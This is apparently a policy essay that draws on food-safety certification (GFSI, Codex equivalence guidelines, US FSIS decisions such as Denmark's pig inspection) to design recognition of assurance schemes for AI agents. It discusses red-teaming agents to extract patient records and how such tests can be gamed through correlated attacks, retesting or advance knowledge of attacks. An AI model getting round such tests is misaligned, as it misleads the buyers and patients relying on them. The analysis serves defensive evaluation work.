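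Requiring detailed practices doesn't suit every producer. GLOBALGAP, the scheme for farms, now has two editions of its main standard. DNV's *The updated GLOBALG.A.P. IFA Version 6* explains that one edition focuses on outcomes and has simpler checklists, since GFSI's requirements are not relevant to all producers. The other is for producers whose customers insist on GFSI recognition, and Vertical Farm Daily's *GLOBALG.A.P. Integrated Farm Assurance standards officially recognized by GFSI* confirms that producers need this edition to get it. Having two editions is no burden for DNV, which sells certification, but for a grower whose customers want different editions, it brings back some of the duplication that GFSI was founded to remove.

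A dispute about auditors' education shows the same trade-off. The benchmark requires a relevant degree or higher education course "or equivalent", and the handbook gave long-serving auditors no exemption. After complaints, GFSI explained that professional training, industry qualifications and experience can count as equivalent. GFSI wants competent auditors, and a degree is only an easily checked sign of competence. Equivalence is harder to judge, and the task falls to certification bodies, which have a reason to be generous because they need auditors. The scheme owner is supposed to oversee these bodies.

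Outcome clauses are attractive for AI because methods change quickly. A clause requiring a particular filter against malicious prompts could be out of date within months, whereas "no customer can obtain another customer's records" would still make sense. But nobody can observe this outcome directly, and an assessor can only attack the agent for a while and report what happened. Where no good measurement exists, the benchmark has to prescribe a practice, such as regular attacks by outsiders, and require the supplier to disclose the results.

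### Why a total score misleads

Suppose an AI benchmark has 100 clauses worth one point each, and a scheme needs at least 95 points to be recognised. Scheme A lacks five clauses on training records and document control, so it scores 95. Scheme B lacks only the clause that requires suppliers to stop an agent from showing one patient's records to another. It scores 99, so it looks like the better scheme.

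To illustrate with invented figures, each of scheme A's gaps costs a typical supplier about €1,000 a year, or €5,000 in total. Scheme B's gap creates a 10% chance each year of a leak that costs €5 million. That is an expected loss of €500,000 a year, a hundred times scheme A's, even though scheme B has the higher score.

The score is misleading because it counts how many clauses a scheme lacks, while the harm depends on which ones are missing. Let clause *i* be worth *w*ᵢ points, *p*ᵢ be the yearly probability of an accident if the clause is missing, and *h*ᵢ be the harm from that accident. A scheme loses the sum of *w*ᵢ over its missing clauses, and its expected yearly harm is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ over the same clauses. If each *w*ᵢ is proportional to *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ, the two sums always rank schemes in the same order. Giving every clause one point can rank them differently when some gaps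 are far more harmful than others.

The recognition body could give dangerous gaps more weight, but it would need to know their probabilities and harms, and it has little evidence of either for rare AI accidents. Even with correct weights, a scheme that needs 95% of the points can miss any one clause worth 5% or less and still pass. Only clauses worth more than 5% are compulsory, and there can be at most 19 of them, because 20 would add up to more than 100%. A benchmark with 25 indispensable clauses therefore could not make them all compulsory by weighting.

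Adding points also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but perfect training records don't help a patient whose diagnosis has leaked.

A scheme should therefore have to meet every critical clause, whatever it scores elsewhere. A clause is critical if leaving it out could lead to severe harm even when the scheme meets all the others. GFSI applies a similar rule to companies with many sites, such as warehouse chains. If one site fails a critical requirement, the whole company does not gain certification (clause 6.27).

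GFSI is even stricter with schemes. It calculates no total, and a "partly aligned" rating on any clause counts as a finding that the scheme owner has to correct. This is workable because the owner has months to rewrite its rules. It also avoids arguments about which clauses are critical, which is important because each owner would like its own weak spots to count as minor.

However, if every clause is compulsory, the owner of a sound scheme can spend months on a trivial one, and a reviewer who has to pass or fail a vague one may let it through. A new AI benchmark will have several vague clauses, so it would be better to make a short list compulsory from the start and give scheme owners a fixed period, perhaps a year, to meet the rest.

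### How often to revise

GFSI began preparing its latest revision in October 2022, but the working group of food companies, certification bodies and owners of recognised schemes did not draft the text until 2024. The public consultation that summer brought 2,672 comments from 68 respondents. GFSI (2024) sorted the comments into those it accepted at least in part, those based on a misunderstanding of a clause, those that raised ideas for further discussion, and those on which the working group could not agree.

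GFSI published the benchmark in late 2024 and planned to take applications from January 2025. After more complaints from users, it postponed the start to 17 November 2025 and gave already recognised schemes until May 2026 to apply. Public consultations on CanadaGAP, Japan's JFS-C and version 7 of FSSC 22000 followed between May and October 2026. BRCGS, another large scheme, changed its rules to match the new benchmark for audits from 10 August 2026, according to ZHAW's *BRCGS*. By then, nearly four years had passed since the work began, so an AI benchmark on the same timetable would have been started a month before the release of ChatGPT.

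Schemes also change between versions of the benchmark, and recognition lags behind. Food Safety Tech's *FSSC 22000 Version 6 Achieves GFSI Recognition* reported that the owner of FSSC 22000 published version 6 in March 2023 and that GFSI recognised it in August 2024. By then, version 6 had been mandatory for companies for more than four months. Certificates from a version still under review don't count as GFSI-recognised, so a supplier can meet all its scheme's requirements and still lack the recognised certificate its customer wants. GFSI now lets a certified site request an extension of its old certificate's recognition to cover such a gap.

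GFSI accepts no applications from new schemes in the year before it publishes a new version of its benchmark. If an AI recognition body copied this rule and revised its benchmark every year, no new scheme could ever apply.

Some parts of an AI benchmark go out of date faster than others, so they can be revised on different schedules. Clauses on auditors' independence could stay unchanged for three years or more. The attacks that assessors use would have to change every few months, so they could be listed in an annex that the recognition body updates without revising the rest of the benchmark. The body should keep some attacks secret until assessors have used them, because a developer who knows them in advance can prepare for those and neglect others.

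### A sketch of an AI benchmark

The ten draft clauses below follow GFSI's division and suit the kind of AI agent that HITRUST and AIUC-1 certify. Most adapt a requirement or practice of a published AI scheme, and two come from the proposed frontier audit levels.

| Draft clause | Adapted from | Is there an agreed measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| **How the owner runs the scheme** | | |
| 1. Auditors come from an accredited body that meets the extra requirements for AI certifiers | ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes |
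| 2. Someone who did not carry out the assessment reviews it before the certificate is granted | HITRUST | Yes |
| 3. Auditors choose which records to read and which staff to interview | Frontier audit levels | In part: no agreed sample size |
| 4. Each certificate states its key assumptions and lapses when one fails | Frontier audit levels | **No**: no agreed threshold for a significant change to a model |
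| 5. A public register shows who assessed each supplier, and how | STAR for AI | Yes |
| **What the supplier does** | | |
| 6. The supplier limits which data and tools the agent can use | AIUC-1 and HITRUST | Yes, for access rights |
| 7. Outsiders attack the agent every quarter with new scenarios, and the supplier corrects severe failures | AIUC-1 | **No**: no agreed measure of robustness |
| 8. The supplier keeps logs that allow it to reconstruct an incident | ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes |
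| 9. The supplier reports serious incidents to the authorities | EN 18286 | Yes |
| 10. The supplier tests whether the agent treats groups of people unfairly | IEEE CertifAIEd and AI Verify | **No**: no agreed measure of bias |

"Yes" means only that two competent assessors with the same evidence would usually agree. For example, they can compare a list of access rights with what the agent can actually reach, or the date of an incident with the date of the report. Deciding whether two different sets of attacks are equally demanding is a separate problem that is part of judging equivalence.

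For the hospital, clauses 2, 4, 6 and 7 are critical. An agent with access to every patient's file could cause a serious leak however good its logs are, and a certificate for a model that the supplier replaced in March is weak evidence about the one in use in June. Clauses 4 and 7 are awkward because they are critical but have no agreed measurement.

Leaving out clauses 4 and 7 would make the benchmark tidier but much less useful. The recognition body can instead require the measurable part of each. For clause 4, it could treat any replacement of the underlying model as a significant change until someone finds a better threshold. This will sometimes force a supplier to retest after a harmless update, but missing a harmful update would be worse. For clause 7, an assessor can verify that outsiders ran the attacks, that the scenarios were new, and that the supplier corrected and retested every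 failure that exposed a patient's records. The scheme would publish the number of attempted and successful attacks without setting a pass mark for general robustness.

If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the true success rate below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who automated 10,000 attempts would still expect about ten successes. The estimate also covers only attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker could invent another kind.

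Copying GFSI's ownership rules would cause a more immediate problem, because they would exclude the two most comparable AI schemes regardless of their requirements. Clause 1.3 bars a scheme owner from certifying against its own scheme, but HITRUST and the start-up behind AIUC-1 both issue their own certificates. GFSI also requires internationally recognised accreditation, which could exclude others because the recognition arrangement among accreditation bodies did not cover AI management systems at the end of 2025.

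GFSI's ban is sensible because an owner that also grants certificates earns money from each one and has nobody above it to object when it is too generous. The buyers could admit both schemes for, say, two years, on condition that the outside auditor sends its findings directly to the recognition body and that the owner explains in writing any certificate it grants against the auditor's advice. After that, the owners would have to hand certification to somebody else. HITRUST and the start-up may well refuse, because reviewing assessments and running tests are a large part of what they sell. The buyers should therefore settle this condition with them before paying anyone to compare the clauses.

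## Judging whether different requirements protect equally well

A scheme can achieve the purpose of a benchmark clause without following its wording. For example, one draft clause for AI agents requires attacks by outsiders every quarter. A scheme owner might reply that its suppliers keep permanent in-house attack teams, and that this protects customers just as well. The recognition body then has to find out whether the different measure has the same effect, which it can't do by comparing the two texts. Food regulators have had a written method for judging this since 2003.

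### The Codex method

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003) put into practice the food treaty's rule that a different measure counts as equivalent if it reaches the importing country's level of protection.

The importing country may express that level of protection as a number or in words. It should explain how its own measure achieves the level, and the measure should achieve it in practice. An importer that has never checked whether its own rules work therefore has weak grounds for rejecting another country's.

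The exporting country must prove that its requirements protect equally well, and must let the importer's officials examine its system. This is sensible, since the exporter knows its own system best and wants the trade. Meeting these demands is costly for poor countries, so Codex asks importers to look favourably on their requests for technical help.

Codex suggests nine steps:

1. The exporter picks the measure it wants to replace and asks what the measure is for.
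2. The importer explains the purpose, including the risks that the measure addresses.
3. The importer specifies, as precisely as possible, an objective basis for comparing the two measures. The exporter can ask to discuss it.
4. The exporter submits evidence, such as a risk assessment, that its measure achieves the importer's level of protection.
5. The importer reviews the evidence and, if it is adequate, decides whether the measure does so.
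6. If the importer has concerns, it explains them early and suggests remedies where it can.
7. The exporter supplies more information or changes its proposal.
8. The importer announces its decision within a reasonable time, with reasons if it refuses.
9. The two sides try to resolve any remaining disagreement.

The third step does the most to keep the process fair, because without an agreed basis of comparison, the importer can always find some way in which the foreign measure is worse, and the exporter some way in which it is better.

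The right basis depends on the kind of measure. Codex sorts food measures into three classes, which have rough counterparts in AI assurance:

| Class | Food examples | Likely basis of comparison | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Food laws, enforcement authorities | Qualitative, such as whether a law can achieve broad safety goals | A scheme owner's power to withdraw certificates |
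| Programme | Monitoring, laboratory capability, arrangements for audits | A mixture of both | A documented process for attacking the agent |
| Specific requirement | Factory design, inspection procedures, laboratory tests | Quantitative, such as how far each measure controls the hazard | A set number of attacks without a failure |

An importer can also limit its examination to the disputed measure if it has traded with the exporter for years and trusts the rest of the exporter's system. If the two have never traded, it has to consider the surrounding controls as well. Similarly, a hospital that has never dealt with a scheme would need to look at the scheme's auditors before relying much on its test results.

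The 2003 text is one of three Codex guidelines on equivalence. *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems* (Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt, 2024) describes the other two, a 1999 guide to agreements on inspection and certification and a 2023 guide to comparing whole national food control systems. Codex is trying to merge all three, but progress has been slow. The responsible committee sent the merged draft back for further work in September 2024, according to the US Department of Agriculture. A working group in Oslo prepared the draft for the committee's next session, in Perth in October 2026 (Codex Alimentarius, *CCFICS / Norway hosts intersessional work to progress key texts*).

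Wearne and his co-authors, all current or former Codex officials, call the guidelines "appropriate but underutilised". The officials would naturally think well of their own guidelines, so their admission that countries seldom use them is better evidence than their praise. The American experience suggests that one reason is how long a full determination takes.

### How the United States admits a foreign inspection system

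Before a country can export meat, poultry or egg products to the United States, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) must find the country's inspection system equivalent. FSIS's *Process for Evaluating the Equivalence of Foreign Meat and Poultry Food Regulatory Systems* (2003) stresses that this is a one-sided decision, not mutual recognition. The foreign country doesn't have to accept American meat in return. Similarly, a hospital could accept a new AI scheme without waiting for that scheme's other customers to accept the hospital's usual one.

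Under FSIS's *Determining Initial and Reinstating the Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*, the foreign government first answers a long questionnaire and attaches its laws and procedures. The questions cover six components: government oversight, legal authority and food safety rules, sanitation, hazard control in factories, testing for chemical residues, and testing for microbes. FSIS staff and specialists have 120 working days to review the answers after receiving them in English.

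When a country uses a measure for which FSIS has no criteria, FSIS staff write them. They identify the corresponding American requirement, work out its objective and expected outcome, and set "measurable points" that the foreign measure has to satisfy. They also ask for any further information they need to make a conclusive comparison. The criteria give officials a practical version of the Codex method's basis of comparison.

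If the documents look adequate, FSIS audits the country on site to see whether the system works as described. Its auditors can't visit everything, so they favour the factories, laboratories and government offices that handle large volumes of risky products. When they find a problem at one site, they check whether it recurs at others. The country can often fix a faulty written procedure by sending a new one, but a fault in how inspectors work generally requires another visit. The auditors then pass or fail each of the six components, which avoids the errors of a total score.

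In the last stage, FSIS publishes a proposed rule that would add the country to its list of eligible exporters, considers public comments and issues a final rule. No meat may enter until that rule takes effect. From then on, FSIS relies on the foreign authority for daily inspection and for certifying individual factories, and checks periodically that the system still works.

In 2003 FSIS estimated that the whole process normally took three to five years. That would be too slow for AI agents, but much of the delay comes from examining an entire national system and changing federal regulations, which a group of hospitals would not have to do. The hospitals could still copy the useful part of the last stage by publishing a provisional decision with reasons and inviting objections before anyone relies on it.

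Some countries did not have to go through this. American law used to require foreign systems to be "at least equal to" the American one. When the United States switched to equivalence in the mid-1990s, FSIS automatically judged every already eligible country to be equivalent. This avoided interrupting trade, but "equivalent" then covered both systems that had passed the new evaluation and systems that had passed an older one. A new AI recognition body will face pressure to admit established schemes in the same way, and should at least mark which ones it has examined.

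### Denmark's request to stop handling pigs' lungs and livers

A country that already exports to the United States can ask FSIS to accept a single changed procedure. Danish inspectors traditionally felt the lungs, liver and nearby lymph nodes of slaughtered pigs for signs of disease. In September 2013 Denmark asked to have them only look, unless something seemed wrong. FSIS had already let Denmark stop cutting open lymph nodes in the jaw in 2008 and stop feeling those around the intestines in 2012. FSIS approved the new request in October 2015.

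*Decision Memorandum* (Oestmann, Kadam and colleagues, 2021) records the five criteria that FSIS applied and the evidence for each:

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Danish inspection is at least as effective as American inspection at removing unhealthy animals and unsafe meat | A comparison of visual and traditional inspection on 3,000 pigs, and an assessment of who might eat the affected organs |
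| Other programmes reduce harmful microbes before inspection | Farms send health records to the slaughterhouse, which can't slaughter the pigs without them |
| Diseases such as tuberculosis are no more common than in the United States | Denmark has been free of bovine tuberculosis since 1980 |
| The pigs were born and raised in the country | Only traceable Danish pigs kept indoors qualify |
| The government checks how accurate visual inspection is | Supervisors re-examine samples of carcasses against set error limits |

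The comparison on 3,000 pigs was the only direct test of the new procedure against the old one. Denmark's agricultural industry council and the University of Copenhagen had carried out the risk assessment, and the Technical University of Denmark reviewed it. The assessment identified two conditions, liver abscesses and a kind of pneumonia, that inspectors might overlook if they stopped feeling the organs.

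The memorandum gives conflicting figures for how often visual inspection misses the pneumonia. In one passage, visual inspection missed one case in five and traditional inspection missed one in three, which makes visual inspection the better of the two. In another, visual inspection missed one in three, and there is no figure for traditional inspection. Denmark slaughters about 18 million of these pigs a year and expects 5,400 cases among them, so visual inspection would miss either 1,080 or 1,800 cases.

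The sample was also too small to settle the question. At the national rate of 0.03%, 3,000 pigs would include about one case of the pneumonia. Inspectors found only two liver abscesses in the sample, both by sight. Oestmann and colleagues treat this as support for the claim that abscesses are rare, but two in 3,000 is about fifty times the national rate they quote. Either the sample was unusual or routine inspection records far fewer abscesses than there are.

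FSIS nevertheless had a reasonable case for saying yes, because most of the argument didn't depend on detection rates. In Denmark, nobody eats the lungs of these pigs, and the bacteria that cause the pneumonia are not normally found in the meat and do not spread through food. Most livers go into pet food, and workers handle the rest again before people eat them. Inspectors who feel one carcass after another can spread *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*, which Denmark had identified as the greatest food risks from its pigs. The new procedure would spread fewer of these bacteria, though it might miss a few more diseased organs that would harm nobody.

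The approval covers only indoor pigs of about six months and 220 to 240 pounds, and excludes sows and boars. A vet who has doubts about a herd can still order traditional inspection. Without such limits, the approval would have applied evidence about indoor pigs to animals that nobody had studied.

A measure can also be equivalent for one purpose and worse for another. In *Meat inspection of swine* (2011), the European Food Safety Authority concluded that proposed changes to pig inspection would somewhat reduce the chance of detecting diseases and poor welfare. That matters much more to a farmer or an animal welfare inspector than to an American who eats the pork.

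The American norm has since moved close to Denmark's alternative. The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026) reported that the United States changed its own pig inspection from 20 July 2026. Judging whether a foreign measure is equivalent can therefore lead the importer to ask whether its own is still the best.

### Three hundred attacks or sixty

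Food regulators also have to compare testing programmes. In February 2022 a British government office asked the Food Standards Agency to judge whether Australia's different way of monitoring microbes on red meat was equivalent to British rules. Ebel, Kause and colleagues (2022) proposed a risk measure to help the US Food Safety and Inspection Service interpret the microbiological data that exporters submit.

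Two imaginary schemes, A and B, both test whether an attacker can make an AI agent reveal another person's records. Scheme A requires the agent to withstand 300 independent attacks without a failure, while Scheme B requires only 60. The hospital needs evidence that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed.

Suppose the agent fails each attack with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other attacks. It withstands one attack with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attacks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

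(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This approximation is called the rule of three, and the earlier estimate for 3,000 attacks also used it. It gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, for scheme A and 3/60, or 5%, for scheme B (the exact figures are 0.99% and 4.87%). The bounds have 95% confidence, meaning that a tester who always used this method would set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

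Scheme B is therefore not equivalent to scheme A for the hospital. An agent that passes B may well be excellent, but B doesn't provide the evidence that the hospital needs. The difference is easiest to see in how often agents of varying quality would pass:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing A | Chance of passing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1% | 5% | 55% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 16% |
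| 5% | Almost none | 5% |

An agent that fails against 3% of attacks, three times the rate the hospital accepts, has about a one in six chance of passing scheme B and almost no chance of passing scheme A. Both schemes are good enough for a retailer that accepts a 5% failure rate.

The table also shows that scheme A rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the rate the hospital allows, fails almost four times out of five. A different scheme could require 480 attacks and allow one failure, which also gives an upper bound of about 1%. A crosswalk would make this scheme look more lenient than A because it allows a failure. The two schemes are equivalent for the hospital, and the longer test would pass somewhat more of the good agents.

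In the seventh Codex step, the exporter can change its proposal. The owner of scheme B could do the same by offering 240 more attacks on the same version of the agent, under the same conditions. If the agent withstands all of them, the total will reach the 300 the hospital requires.

The same mathematics applies to the Danish livers. Inspectors found two abscesses by sight and, as far as anyone knew, missed none. The approximation 3/*n* doesn't work for a sample this small, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the share missed. On that evidence alone, visual inspection could miss three out of four abscesses, so FSIS needed its other arguments.

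### Where the rule of three fails

The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, but in practice they often aren't. A tester who needs 300 attacks may think of 30 and write each in ten ways. If the agent always responds the same way to all ten versions, the tester has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. The 300 attacks under scheme A would then give weaker evidence than 60 independent attacks under scheme B.

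Versions of an attack are usually only partly alike, and survey statisticians have a correction for this. If *n* trials come in groups of *m* similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, they count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent trials. For example, 300 attacks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 count as 300/5.5, or about 55. This is only a rough guide, because nobody can estimate the correlation well from a test without failures. A recognition body should therefore ask how the attacks were generated and how many distinct ideas they contain before it looks at the total.

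Real attackers also read the agent's answer, change their approach and try again, rather than picking attacks at random from a list. Even if every attempt had only a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better still, and then there is no fixed *p* to estimate. One remedy is to count a whole campaign as a single trial, such as a skilled person spending two hours trying to get one patient's record. But 300 such campaigns would take 600 hours of skilled work, and few suppliers would want to pay for that.

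The two schemes may also test under different settings, one with the agent's live tools and long conversations and the other with neither. They can also define failure differently. Suppose scheme A counts a failure only when the agent reveals a complete patient record, while scheme B counts any leaked detail, such as a date of birth. If one leak in ten exposes a complete record, B's bound of 5% on any leak corresponds to about 0.5% for complete records. B would then give the hospital better evidence than A about leaks of complete records. Before anyone compares numbers, the schemes have to agree on the version of the agent, its tools and instructions, the length of a conversation and the definition of a failure.

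Allowing repeated attempts at certification also weakens a requirement. An agent that fails 3% of attacks has a 16% chance of passing scheme B once. If its supplier can retake the test with fresh attacks, the same agent has about an 83% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. A fair comparison therefore has to include the rules on retesting, and the scheme owner should disclose failed attempts along with the successful one.

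Under agreed conditions, the numbers can still show that scheme B is too weak for the hospital, which is reason enough to refuse it. They are less reliable evidence that a scheme is strong enough, because each of these problems tends to make an agent look safer than it is.

### Comparing a test result with a documented process

Suppose scheme D requires the supplier to have a documented process for red-teaming, which means having people attack the agent to find its weaknesses, but doesn't specify a number of attacks. The hospital wants to know whether this requirement is equivalent to scheme A's.

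Scheme D gives no failure rate to compare. One supplier might employ six specialists who attack every new version for a month. Another might write a two-page procedure under which a junior developer spends one afternoon a year on such attacks. Both have a documented process, so an auditor who checks only for that would have to pass both.

The outcome requirement is not always better. Scheme A's result applies to one version of the agent and one set of attacks. If the supplier changes the model a month later, the 300 attacks provide little evidence about the new version, whereas a good red-teaming process would include testing it before release. People who keep looking for weaknesses may also find a kind of attack that isn't on scheme A's list. Over a year, the better suppliers under scheme D could protect patients more than scheme A does, but scheme D's certificate doesn't distinguish them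 from the worst suppliers.

The recognition body can partly judge equivalence by measuring what the process produces. It could draw 20 agents at random from those certified under scheme D and put each through scheme A's test. New Zealand gave FSIS this kind of evidence when it wanted trained slaughterhouse employees to take over some of government inspectors' examinations of sheep, goat and cattle carcasses. According to FSIS's *Individual Sanitary Measure (ISM) Equivalence Determinations* (2022), a trial found no difference between the two groups' performance on certain checks for defects, and FSIS accepted the change in 2011. Government inspectors still examine every carcass for food safety problems.

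A small sample limits what such a trial can show. Even if all 20 agents passed, up to about 14% of scheme D's certified agents might still fail, based on the exact form of the rule of three. That may be acceptable to the retailer, but the hospital would want a larger sample or other evidence.

Regulators do sometimes reach a judgement without any measured rate. In 2019 FSIS allowed the United Kingdom to use trained contract staff, outside direct government supervision, for some inspections, and in 2020 it allowed Costa Rica to do the same. FSIS didn't ask how many diseased carcasses such staff would miss. It required that:

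- the government has formally given them power to inspect and to enforce the rules
- the government monitors and assesses them
- they have suitable education and training
- the government can remove those who perform badly
- they have no conflicts of interest with the industry
- the slaughterhouse does not pay them directly.

These conditions are specific enough for an auditor to find that one is unmet. The last is awkward for AI assurance because suppliers normally pay their assessors directly.

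Codex allows for qualitative evidence where nobody has quantified the control of a hazard, but the importer has to consider whether the description is adequate and how uncertain the data are. For a red-teaming process, several kinds of evidence could support a judgement:

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers' skills, independence, time and access | Whether they could have found serious weaknesses | Capable people may still do little |
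| Records of weaknesses found, corrected and retested | Whether the process changes the product | The team may record only the easy ones |
| Known flaws that the recognition body plants in a test copy | What share of them the team finds | Real flaws may be harder to find |
| Attacks by a second team on the same agent | What the first team missed | Both teams may share a blind spot |
| Incidents after certification | Whether customers suffered harm | Suppliers may not notice or report leaks |

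Planting flaws is probably the most useful test for the effort it takes. It produces a number without requiring hundreds of attacks, and a supplier can't pass it by improving its paperwork. If the team finds only 4 of 20 planted flaws, the hospital has good reason to reject the process.

A record with no findings is the hardest to interpret. A team that has found no weaknesses in a year may be attacking a very secure agent, or may not be trying hard. The recognition body can't tell which unless flaws are planted for the team to find or a second team tests the same agent. Since the burden of proof is on the scheme's owner, the recognition body should otherwise treat equivalence as unproven.

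A qualitative judgement should also state its limits, as the Danish approval did. The evidence might support accepting scheme D for agents that handle order histories, provided that at least two outside specialists attack each new version and somebody retests every weakness they find. It would not support the much broader claim that scheme D is equivalent to scheme A. The supplier and the hospital can both check the narrower claim.

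### Does AI have a level of protection to compare with?

The method depends on knowing what level of protection the buyer requires. One could object that AI has no agreed level. There is no accepted limit on how often an agent may leak a record, mislead a patient or obey an attacker, so there would be no set level against which to judge equivalence.

The food treaty never required such agreement. Each importing country sets its own level of protection, and two countries can set different levels for the same meat. FSIS treats this choice as a value judgement that needs no scientific basis, and a country may even choose zero risk. The country must then show scientifically that the hazard is real and that its measures address it. A hospital can likewise choose its own level for AI agents without waiting for a world standard.

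Suppose the hospital expects about 200 serious attempts a year to extract records through the agent and will tolerate no more than two successes, a limit of 1%. The retailer expects the same number of attempts but holds only order histories, so it decides it can tolerate ten successes, or 5%. These figures are guesses at first, but unlike "high security", they can be corrected if, for example, the hospital finds that it misjudged the number of attempts.

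A buyer that can't state a number can still compare schemes. FSIS asked whether Danish inspection was at least as effective as its own, rather than setting a maximum number of diseased pigs' lungs for Denmark. The hospital could ask whether a new scheme finds at least as many weaknesses as the one it already accepts. Comparing schemes is quicker than setting a number, but it assumes without evidence that the existing scheme is good enough. If that scheme misses half of all serious weaknesses, a new scheme that also misses half will count as equivalent.

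Too many levels would bring back the duplication that recognition is meant to remove. If 500 hospitals each chose their own limit, a scheme owner might have to prove equivalence 500 times. Buyers could avoid most of this by agreeing on two or three levels for each kind of use, such as one for agents with access to medical records and another for agents that only answer questions about opening hours. A hospital with unusual needs could still ask for more.

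The reply to the objection is convincing for such products, where the buyer knows the use and suffers much of the harm. It is weaker for frontier models that could contribute to a catastrophe. A public authority has to set the level for those models, for the same reason that it should have the final say on recognition. Testing also cannot confirm that a system meets a very strict level. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million independent attempts without a failure. That many attempts may be feasible with automated attacks, but not with skilled human testers.

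For such harms, the authority would have to express its level of protection partly in words. It might require that no single failure could cause the harm, so a model that answers a dangerous question would still have to pass a separate control before it could act on it. Assessors could then compare two schemes by checking which controls each requires, testing each control separately, and looking for faults that would disable several at once. They could not simply multiply the controls' failure rates, because an attacker who gets past one control may have learned how to get past the next.

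## Cutting repeated audits without losing information

Even when two schemes are found to protect equally well, a supplier saves nothing until its customers stop asking for both. Supporters of recognition usually claim that repeated audits cost money, that they tire people and so make auditing worse, and that recognition reduces them. Repeated audits obviously cost money, though the amount is poorly known. Good evidence links inspectors' long days to fewer findings, but it comes from restaurants and doesn't cover the staff under inspection. The evidence that recognition reduces audits is mostly testimony from people who promote or sell certification.

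### What repeated audits cost

In DNV's *One Partner, Multiple Standards*, an unnamed food supplier complains that it spent so much time preparing for the next audit that it made no progress on its food safety systems. DNV sells combined audits, so it has a commercial reason to repeat the complaint. The complaint is believable, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

In *The Value of Food Safety Audits* (March 2025), Cwikowski and Kahraman announced a worldwide survey of auditors and food safety managers, with results planned for that year. One of its ten topics was the cost of holding several certifications. Almost 25 years after leading retailers founded GFSI, two specialists with long careers in the industry still thought this cost needed measuring. Anyone with the link could take the survey, and open surveys tend to attract people with strong views on the subject.

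Auditors complain too. In the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety, an auditor named Wester describes colleagues who do two or three audits a week, travel from Monday to Friday and still have reports to write. Wester, who helped start an association for auditors, says they burn out too quickly. Recognition would not necessarily reduce their workload, because a certification body that does fewer audits at one factory could send the same auditors to another.

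### What happened when Walmart required certification

Walmart told its food suppliers to obtain a certificate from a GFSI-recognised scheme by July 2009. *Identifying leading indicators for implementation of food safety standards*, by Crandall and colleagues, describes a later online survey of 174 of these suppliers. Walmart commissioned the survey and the University of Arkansas led it. The surveyed suppliers ran 406 factories, according to the Consumer Goods Forum, which coordinates GFSI.

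The suppliers could choose a scheme, but they could hardly refuse certification if they wanted to keep Walmart's business. Quality Assurance Magazine (2012) reported that most had to change their food safety systems to qualify, and that most thought the changes had made their products safer. They also had to train their employees more. The first certificate therefore added work, which would be offset only if other customers later dropped their own audits.

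These are opinions from companies that had just spent money on certification at a large customer's request. The suppliers may have been right that their food was safer, but their opinions can't show whether they had fewer audits. To find that out, researchers would have to count every audit at the same factories before and after certification, including customers' own visits. They would also need a comparison group that Walmart's rule did not affect, since the number of audits could have been changing anyway.

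Recognition can increase the total number of audits, because certified companies often demand certificates from their own suppliers. Lott, of the certification body SGS, told Food Quality & Safety that this demand had spread from Walmart's suppliers as far as makers of packaging. The review *Revisiting Key Performance Indicators That Evaluate Food Safety Management Systems* describes global food companies that track what share of their suppliers hold a GFSI-recognised certificate and aim for 100%.

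Suppose a biscuit factory replaces four customer audits with one certification audit, and then requires certificates from five small ingredient suppliers that had never been audited. The factory has three fewer audits, but the supply chain as a whole has two more. This may be a good trade, because the suppliers are now checked. But it means a count of certificates or audits across an industry can't show whether recognition has removed any duplication.

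### Inspectors find less as the day goes on

The best evidence on tired inspectors comes from *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017). It covers 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses that 86 local government inspectors carried out between 2007 and 2015 in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois.

Ibanez and Toffel compared the number of violations that the same inspector cited at the same business on different occasions. A strict inspector or a permanently dirty kitchen therefore could not distort the result. They also allowed for the time of day, the month and year, the type of inspection and how many times the business had been inspected before. Their main estimates were:

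| Circumstance | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each inspection the inspector had already done that day | 3.15% fewer |
| The inspection was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.07% fewer |
| Each violation the inspector had cited at the previous business | 1.51% more |
| The previous business had clearly got worse since its last inspection | 8% more |
| The inspector had inspected this business before | 11% fewer |

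Inspectors cited about 2.4 violations per visit on average, so a drop of 3.15% means roughly one missed violation in every 13 inspections. The drop accumulates over the day, reaching about 9% by the fourth inspection.

Ibanez and Toffel found no support for the alternative explanation that inspectors leave the cleanest kitchens until last. If anything, they found the opposite. Businesses with more violations at their previous inspection were inspected very slightly later in the day, and those likely to make an inspector finish late had averaged 3.1 violations the previous time, against 2.3 for the others. The result on late finishes is less secure than the rest, because it lost statistical significance when they controlled for each hour of the day. This didn't surprise them, since an inspection that runs late also tends to start late.

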